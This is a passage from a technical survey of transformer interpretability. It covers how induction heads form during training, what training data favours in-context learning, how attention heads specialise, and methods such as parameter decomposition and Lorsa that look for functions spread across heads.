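Training then proceeds in two stages. In the first, only the first layer changes. The push on the score that position i gives to position j is roughly proportional to G_ij minus its attention-weighted average over positions, with

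G_ij = E[Σ_a Σ_b (π(b|a)/μ(b)) P(s_j = a, s_i = b)] − 1

Here s_i is the symbol at position i, μ(b) is how common symbol b is in sequences generated from the table, and E averages over tables. For the previous position, G is a form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one symbol helps predict another. A symbol further back can affect s_i only through the symbols in between, so it is less useful for predicting s_i. Training therefore increases attention to the previous position most strongly, and that position eventually gets almost all the attention.

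Suppose there are only two symbols. Half of the sequences repeat the last symbol with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1.

| Position attended to | G if the rule varies | G if every sequence repeats with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0 | 0.80 |
| One back | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Two back | 0 | 0.51 |
| Three back | 0.41 | 0.41 |

If the rule never varied, the head would start by attending from each token to itself. The proof excludes this case by assuming that, averaged over all the tables, every symbol is equally likely to follow every other.

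In the second stage, the first layer stays fixed while the second layer trains. Each symbol's score for matching itself grows to about the logarithm of the sequence length T. The error in the predicted probabilities then shrinks like a power of 1/T, and the model works on tables unlike those it trained on.

Nichani and colleagues fixed all the other weights, including those that copy the result, so their proof covers less of the joint problem than the stages suggest. They chose this pattern because small models had learned it when all their weights were trained. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) extends the theory to symbols that depend on several earlier ones, with multiple heads, a feed-forward layer and normalisation. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) plots the loss against the strengths of the mark and the match, assuming that the output weights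 adjust quickly. The loss is flat when both strengths are near zero and drops sharply when both are around 1, which is consistent with a long plateau followed by sudden learning.

### What the data must contain

A model won't learn to search its context if memorising works better. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) tested this with labelled images. In-context learning required many image classes and burstiness, meaning that items from the same class appeared together in a sequence. More burstiness improved in-context learning and reduced memorising. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) found that enough burstiness can make a model skip its memorising phase, consistent with Reddy's 2023 experiments.

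In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, more classes had the opposite effect and delayed the circuit. The two results are compatible. When memorising is possible, adding classes makes memorising harder and so favours searching the context. With random labels, memorising is already impossible, so extra classes only make matching harder. In the same experiments, extra labels delayed copying. Bietti and colleagues saw a similar split in their character data. Having few triggers, or only rare ones, seemed to slow the learning of the output matrix, while triggers that changed between sequences seemed to slow the learning of matching.

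For text, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, separate two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A after A was followed by some other token B. Reliability is the probability that B then follows again. They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations and fitted a boundary for the formation of induction heads:

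reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The boundary is at 37% reliability when 10% of tokens are repeats of this kind, and at 89% when only 1% are. The fit is approximate, since at 10% frequency heads formed at 30% reliability, below the fitted boundary of 37%.

Reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces the same number of repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first combination led to induction heads. In the second, copying the token that followed the earlier occurrence would be wrong nine times out of ten.

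Repetition alone was not enough to form induction heads either. When the next token didn't depend on the current one, no head developed their usual attention pattern, even at 90% repetition frequency and reliability, though some other measures showed partly similar behaviour.

### Predicting the onset

Aoyama and colleagues also found that the onset depends on how much text each training step contains, and not detectably on model size. For batches of B texts with C tokens each, the number of steps is about

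574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

| Texts per step | Tokens per text | Predicted steps | Predicted training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

With larger batches, induction heads begin to form after fewer training steps but more tokens. The formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues saw is therefore unlikely to hold for all language models.

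With longer texts, the circuit forms in fewer training steps here, but it forms later in the theory of Muşat and colleagues. A longer context in their task only adds wrong items to search through, but in natural text it also adds repeated pairs and gives each step more tokens to learn from.

The onset of induction heads doesn't seem to depend on a special batch of data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated how much individual training examples contributed to induction heads and found the influential ones spread evenly over training. The heads still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the examples during the 100 steps when they normally emerge. The toy model of three interacting parts would predict this, since steady progress in each part can produce a sudden change in their product.

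### Building the circuit in advance

If the circuit takes time to form, a model that already has it should learn faster. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested this with 127-million-parameter models. They trained a model on 100 million words of English, replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output head, and trained it again on different English text. After 10 million words of the second training, its perplexity was 45% lower than that of a model with random starting weights.

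They then copied the donor's first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a random model. After 30 million words, this model had 79% of the donor's advantage, compared with 37% when they copied the first layer and six random heads. Resetting the circuit in the donor left only 6% of the advantage. A circuit that they wrote by hand, using measurements of the donor but none of its weights, worked as well as the whole donor:

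| Starting weights | Perplexity after 30 million words |
|---|---|
| Random | 88.4 |
| Donor | 70.9 |
| Random, with a hand-built circuit | 70.5 |

This is much better evidence that the circuit speeds up learning than the fact that it appears when the loss drops. But Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, not in-context learning.

With rotary encoding, a previous-token head needs nearly constant queries and keys. In the donor, the first layer's MLP supplied the constant vector that produced them. Removing the MLP's output cut one head's attention to the previous token from 0.99 to 0.03, and replacing the output with its average restored that attention completely. Copying the previous-token heads without the first layer was therefore much less useful.

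The advantage was temporary. Randomly initialized models formed their own induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words, and after 300 million words the donor's lead was about 1%. By then, the best of several models first trained on sequences of nested and crossing brackets was slightly ahead of the English donor, even though it had not learned an induction circuit from the brackets.

### Heads that change after formation

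In larger models, the circuit appears early but the heads in it change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. About two thirds of the final induction heads already showed the pattern within the first 0.3–2% of training. Many other early induction heads later lost it, so of all the heads in either the early or the final group, only about a third were in both.

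Some of these heads became attention sinks, and removing them no longer affected induction. Others became duplicate-token heads, and removing those still did. A head can therefore drop out of the usual count of induction heads while remaining part of the circuit. In OLMo, induction heads were present by 23 billion tokens, but sinks did not make up half of all heads until later, by 264 billion. The checkpoints are too far apart to date either change precisely.

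*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that many function-vector heads, which supply the task rather than the answer, first behave like induction heads and then gradually switch. The paper found no heads that switched in the other direction.

The training method can also copy early induction heads into new layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied 3-billion-parameter models that gain layers during training by copying existing ones. Most of the strongest induction heads in the final models descended from copies of early induction heads.

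In-context learning can fade with enough training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that in their small models it was replaced by a hybrid strategy that combines associations stored in the weights with information from the context. The two strategies compete but share parts of their circuits. In-context learning could emerge quickly only because the hybrid strategy was slowly developing at the same time.

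## Do the heads of a layer learn separate jobs?

Only some of a layer's heads become induction heads, although all of them start with the same structure and train on the same loss. If two heads in a layer started with identical matrices, they would receive identical gradients at every step and stay identical. Heads diverge because their random starting weights differ slightly and training can enlarge those differences.

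### A shared direction first, then separate ones

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, follow this process in a simplified model. Each text is a short list of random D-dimensional vectors. One vector, at a random position, also contains a signal, Σ_f θ_f k*_f. The directions k*_f are the same in every text, but the strengths θ_f can vary. The layer has to output the vector that contains the signal.

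Each head h has one trainable vector k_h, which acts as a fixed query, so position j gets the score k_h · x_j. The values are the input vectors themselves, and the layer outputs the average of its heads' mixed values.

When D is large, the course of training depends on only a few numbers, called order parameters:

m_hf = k_h · k*_f,  q_hh' = k_h · k_h'

The alignment m_hf measures how strongly head h responds to direction f, and q_hh' measures how much two heads overlap. Together they determine r, the part of the heads that lies outside all the signal directions and only adds noise to the scores. The loss depends only on m and r, and gradient descent moves both directly down the slope of the loss. With two heads, two signal directions and D = 10,000, this description uses seven numbers instead of 20,000 weights.

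Suppose the first direction always has a positive strength, while the second is positive in half the texts and negative in the other half. Every head benefits from aligning with the first direction, so they all align with it in a time that does not depend on D. The second direction's strength averages to zero, so it does not push the heads consistently either way. Each head starts with a small random alignment to it, of about 1/√D. This alignment grows exponentially, so it takes a time proportional to log D to become noticeable, and squaring D doubles that time. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads learned the first direction by time 1 and moved apart along the second at around time 10.

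If several directions vary between texts, the heads learn the one with the largest variance first. We might expect each head to take over one direction, but heads with an ordinary softmax learn combinations instead. With four heads and two varying directions, training ends like this:

| Head | Alignment with direction 1 | Alignment with direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive |
| 2 | positive | negative |
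| 3 | negative | positive |
| 4 | negative | negative |

The heads first split into two pairs along direction 1, and each pair then split along direction 2. With eight heads, some initially joined the wrong group and later moved, which made the split even. The heads ended up with separate jobs, but every head used both directions, and each job was a combination of signs along them.

A drawback of this division is that a head's attention weights must still sum to 1 when its combination doesn't match the current text. Suppose two heads have opposite vectors and a text has five positions. One head scores the signal position 5, the other scores it −5, and both score every other position 0.

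| How the heads normalise their scores | Weight on the signal | Weight on the other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate softmax for each head | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Extra softmax term with b = 3, output doubled | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| One denominator shared by both heads | 0.95 | 0.05 |

gpt-oss uses the same extra term to let a head's attention weights add up to less than 100%. With the shared denominator, a head with a very high score also takes weight away from the other heads. Sagitova and colleagues prove that if the signal can take opposite signs, separate softmaxes always leave some error. Multiplying each head's output by a learned constant doesn't remove this error, because the constant can't change from text to text.

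With the shared denominator, heads mostly learned single directions instead of combinations. The same contrast appeared in a task with handwritten digits, where ordinary softmax heads each learned a mixture of digits, while heads with a shared denominator learned distinct ones. How distinct the heads' jobs are therefore depends partly on how they normalise attention. However, the model has no trained value or output matrices, which in a real transformer could suppress some of what a mismatched head picks up.

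### Heads learned in turn or all at once

The optimiser also affects how heads develop. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon, the optimiser that gives every singular direction of an update the same size. Their theory uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Each text contains pairs (x_n, y_n) with y_n = w · x_n, where w changes from text to text, and the model has to predict w · x for a new x. Head i has a key vector k_i, a query vector q_i and a single number v_i as its value, so the prediction is

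ŷ = Σ_i v_i (z · k_i)(q_i · x),  where z is the average of y_n x_n over the text

Suppose the inputs have variance λ along one direction, and a head's query and key both lie along it. If the text is long, the head predicts correctly once the product of its three strengths reaches 1/λ. If all three have the same strength a, gradient descent changes each at the rate

da/dt = λ² a² (1 − λa³)

While a is small, it hardly grows, as in the earlier toy model of an induction circuit with three interacting parts. Simplified Muon instead increases each strength at a constant rate until the head is correct. The table shows how long the product of a head's three strengths takes to reach half its final value when a starts at 0.01.

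| Variance of the head's direction | Gradient descent | Simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.78 |

Times can be compared only within a column, because a step means something different for each optimiser. Gradient descent starts with the strongest direction in the data and finishes training one head long before the other starts to learn. Simplified Muon trains both heads together. The theorem assumes that there are as many heads as directions and that each head starts out aligned with one of them. Under these assumptions, both optimisers divide the directions among the heads in the same way, and only the order of learning differs.

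In an experiment with softmax attention, the final division of work among the heads also differed between optimizers. Dragutinović and colleagues trained models with two layers of two heads to count around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed steps. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. On steps of −2, the model trained with plain gradient descent did nearly as well as on steps of 2, while the model trained with the full version of Muon did poorly. The gradient descent model relied mainly on one head, and the Muon model used its heads more equally.

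Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that learning heads one at a time encourages a model to handle related cases with the same head. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the heads as the cause, because the optimiser changed how every matrix learned. They also leave open whether large models trained with Muon have the same problem.

### One head with three functions

Some heads in full-size models look specialised. *Head Pursuit* (2025) approximates a head's output as a combination of a few directions with known meanings, and lists specialised heads found by running Mistral-7B on trivia questions. But a head may behave differently on other kinds of text.

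Luger and colleagues found a clear example in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had studied this head as part of a circuit that measures the width of a line of text. In a broad sample of text, it had three functions:

| Function | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring line width | a line break | an earlier line break |
| Joining years | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Joining split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

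These functions covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at. To check whether the head's internal vectors also differed between functions, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three functions. Researchers call a head with several unrelated functions polysemantic.

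Even a function that seems obvious can have unexpected limits. The head strongly links the two tokens of a year only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year up to 1999 in the same way. Luger and colleagues found this cut-off by trying each year in the same sentence. It had not been visible in the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions gave a different result. None of the texts in which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters, and its OV circuit copied whatever was stored at the attended position in every case examined. Its QK circuit selected relevant content in questions, dialogues and sentiment labels, but used a completely different set of features for each.

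Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has a single high-rank function, meaning one that needs many directions. The evidence for three functions in the first head is stronger, though still incomplete. A stricter test would be to build three heads, one for each function, and check that their combined output reproduces the original head's. The researchers have not yet done this.

### Several functions without superposition

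A neuron in an MLP can also respond to several unrelated things, but it always writes in the same direction. Suppose a neuron that writes along (1, 0) has an activation of 2 for both years and line breaks. Its output is (2, 0) in both cases, so the two meanings are in superposition, and later layers need other neurons to tell which one occurred.

A head can write in as many directions as it has dimensions. For example, it could write (2, 0) for a year and (0, 2) for a line break, and a later layer could tell them apart from this head's output alone. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. Luger and colleagues do not know whether the line-width head avoids superposition, because they have not checked whether other heads share its functions.

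Several heads can perform the same function. In GPT-2 small, head 9.6, a name mover, has one direction that responds mainly to the first token of a text. Ahmad and colleagues report a similar direction in head 10.0. Both heads also move names, so they may share more than one function.

### Dividing the parameters instead of the heads

If one head has several functions and one function can involve several heads, heads may be the wrong pieces to study. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide a model's weights without assuming that each piece belongs to one head. They decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

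W ≈ Σ_c u_c p_c^T

Each piece reads one direction, p_c, and writes one direction, u_c. The method trains the pieces so that only a few matter for any given token and the others can be weakened, in any combination, without changing the model's output. It searches for the combinations that change the output most and trains the pieces to reduce that change. A separate network estimates each piece's causal importance for each token, from 0 if the model can do without the piece to 1 if the model needs it.

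The query matrices of all the heads in a layer stack into one tall matrix, so a single piece can cover every head. It reads the same direction for all of them but writes a different vector, u^h, into the query space of each head h. The keys work the same way. If query piece a reads p_a and writes u_a^h, and key piece b reads n_b and writes w_b^h, the score in head h is

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b (p_a · x_i)(n_b · x_j) (u_a^h)^T R_(j−i) w_b^h / √d_k

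where R_(j−i) is the rotary encoding's rotation. This resembles QK attribution, except that the terms come from pieces of the weights instead of features of the residual stream.

Bushnaq and colleagues use two measures of how strongly a pair of pieces interacts. The static interaction strength, |p_a| |n_b| (u_a^h)^T R_(j−i) w_b^h, comes almost entirely from the weights, with the sign adjusted to match how the pieces usually respond to text. They standardise it within each head because each head has its own softmax. The data-dependent interaction strength is the pair's contribution to the score for two positions in a text, so summing it over all pairs gives the head's full score for those positions.

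They used both measures to study three behaviours in the model's second layer.

| Query piece responds to | Key piece responds to | Resulting attention | Heads involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly every token | nearly every token | to recent tokens | most |
| nearly every token | punctuation, line breaks and some common words | to an earlier boundary in the text | most, at different distances |
| linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" | "it" | from the verb to "it" | mainly one, with a little in another |

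In the first case, the query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%. Their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in the layer's clearest previous-token head and several others. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Subtracting only this pair's contribution from the attention scores had a similar effect. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

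The heads attend to recent tokens for the same reason, but they don't seem to carry the same information. Their OV circuits read from subspaces that overlapped about as much as random subspaces, or slightly less. Spreading attention to recent tokens over several heads may therefore let the layer carry more information than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this evidence as weak.

The third case shows why a piece can respond strongly but have little effect on attention. Its query piece responds to most linking verbs, but it usually matters only after words such as "it" and "there". In "he was excited", the piece responds to "was", but no key matches, so the effect is small. The detector also sometimes attends by mistake from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A different key piece, which responds most to "there", works with the same query piece to detect phrases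 such as "there is".

The decomposition reproduces much but not all of the model's behaviour. When Bushnaq and colleagues randomly weakened the unimportant pieces, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which a similar model could reach with about 27% of the training compute. The decomposition held up reasonably well against a short search for the most damaging combination of weakenings, but a search eight times as long made the outputs very different from the original model's.

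### Is this attention superposition?

In the same model, most query and key pieces have some weight in every head. A month later, in May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attention functions were spread over several heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The two papers do not conflict, because neither group considers sharing a function between heads enough for attention superposition.

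Luger and colleagues are looking for a function that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. The previous-token function doesn't qualify, because one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token and is easy to recognise on its own. Neither does the "it" detector, which works mainly in one head. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term for a layer that spreads its functions over a smaller number of heads, and they do not claim to have shown this.

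The method can also assign one piece to several heads that each work well alone. Suppose two heads read the same direction p and write u^1 and u^2. Stacking their matrices gives a rank-one matrix, so one piece describes both. A piece that spans several heads therefore shows that they use the same information, but not that they depend on each other.

Small models built to show attention superposition have been hard to interpret as well. In an early one from Anthropic, two heads seemed to share five functions. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* reports that in a simpler version, one head made a prediction and the other cancelled it when it was wrong. Each head had a clear task, so the researchers concluded that the heads were combining simple functions into a more complex one.

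### Smaller units in place of heads

Another way to find functions that span multiple heads is to replace a layer's heads with thousands of smaller units, only a few of which are active at a time. In the three methods that do this, each unit writes in a single direction, but the methods make different assumptions about where attention comes from.

| Method | QK side | OV side |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | leaves the model's attention unchanged and does not assign units to heads | describes the layer's combined output, one direction per unit |
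| Multi-token transcoder | gives each unit a fixed combination of the heads' recorded attention weights | reads one feature at the source and writes one direction |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | learns new queries and keys, shared by groups of units | reads one direction and writes one direction |

An attention-output autoencoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on an attention layer's output, after the heads have mixed their values. It can find a feature that several heads produce together, but it can't show why they attended where they did. The heads that contribute to a feature can also change from prompt to prompt.

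Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe multi-token transcoders, which learn what moves and how it moves at the same time. If unit f has activation z_fj at position j, the amount that reaches position i is

Σ_j (Σ_h c_fh α^h_ij) z_fj

The learned number c_fh, which can be negative, determines how much the unit uses head h. This method takes the weights α^h_ij from the original model, so it doesn't explain attention patterns either.

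The transcoder can be used to test for functions that use several heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each unit to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error. The restricted units also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. They regarded this and other results as significant evidence of attention superposition. Luger and colleagues ask for stricter evidence, a specific function that isn't clear from any single head. Units that combine heads could also do better simply because several heads each perform a recognisable version of the same function and contribute part of the output.

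*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, the only one of the three methods that learns its own attention patterns. For Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa replaces the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active at each token. Each group of 128 units shares one set of queries and keys.

These units can be specific. For the prompt "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more units identify 62 in the same way.

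He and colleagues then measured how many of Pythia-160M's original heads each unit draws on, counting the fewest heads that together supply more than 90% of the unit's output. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two and the rest needed three or more. The paper's main text gives the share of units that span several heads as only about 25%, which doesn't match this breakdown.

One of the units that span several heads copies "you" when the text repeats a phrase containing it. It draws almost equally on two heads, but researchers can recognise each as an induction head separately. As with the previous-token pieces, the difficulty is that a unit can span two heads without revealing anything that was hidden in either.

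Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa units with units that imitate the MLPs, so that a graph of Qwen3-1.7B's computation can include both attention and the MLPs. Such graphs still omit part of the computation. In tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa failed to reproduce about 11% of the variance in the attention layer's output. He et al. also tried to find units that compose through their queries or keys, as induction requires, but their early attempts failed.

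### How large is the right unit?

All three methods assume each unit writes in one direction. This suits a skip-trigram, but a head that copies any token has to write in many directions. Lorsa therefore splits induction into separate units for "you", last names, abbreviations and so on. Luger and colleagues think a function like induction might make more sense as a single unit.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size by grouping transcoder units that use the same combination of heads. The group sizes varied smoothly, with no gap between small and large groups. If skip-trigrams and copying were two distinct kinds of function, we would expect many small groups and a few large ones.

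Small units work even less well on the QK side. Lorsa's accuracy fell sharply when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one query feature and one key feature. About a thousand induction pairs accounted for nearly all of what they could reconstruct. Adding more pairs hardly helped, and the reconstruction remained poor. Both results fit the evidence from "Aunt Sally" that even simple induction matches more than one property at a time.

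A single layer may also be too narrow a unit to study. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the values of two layers that contain induction heads, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. Some functions may therefore be spread across layers as well as heads, and none of these methods, in the forms compared here, would capture all of such a function.
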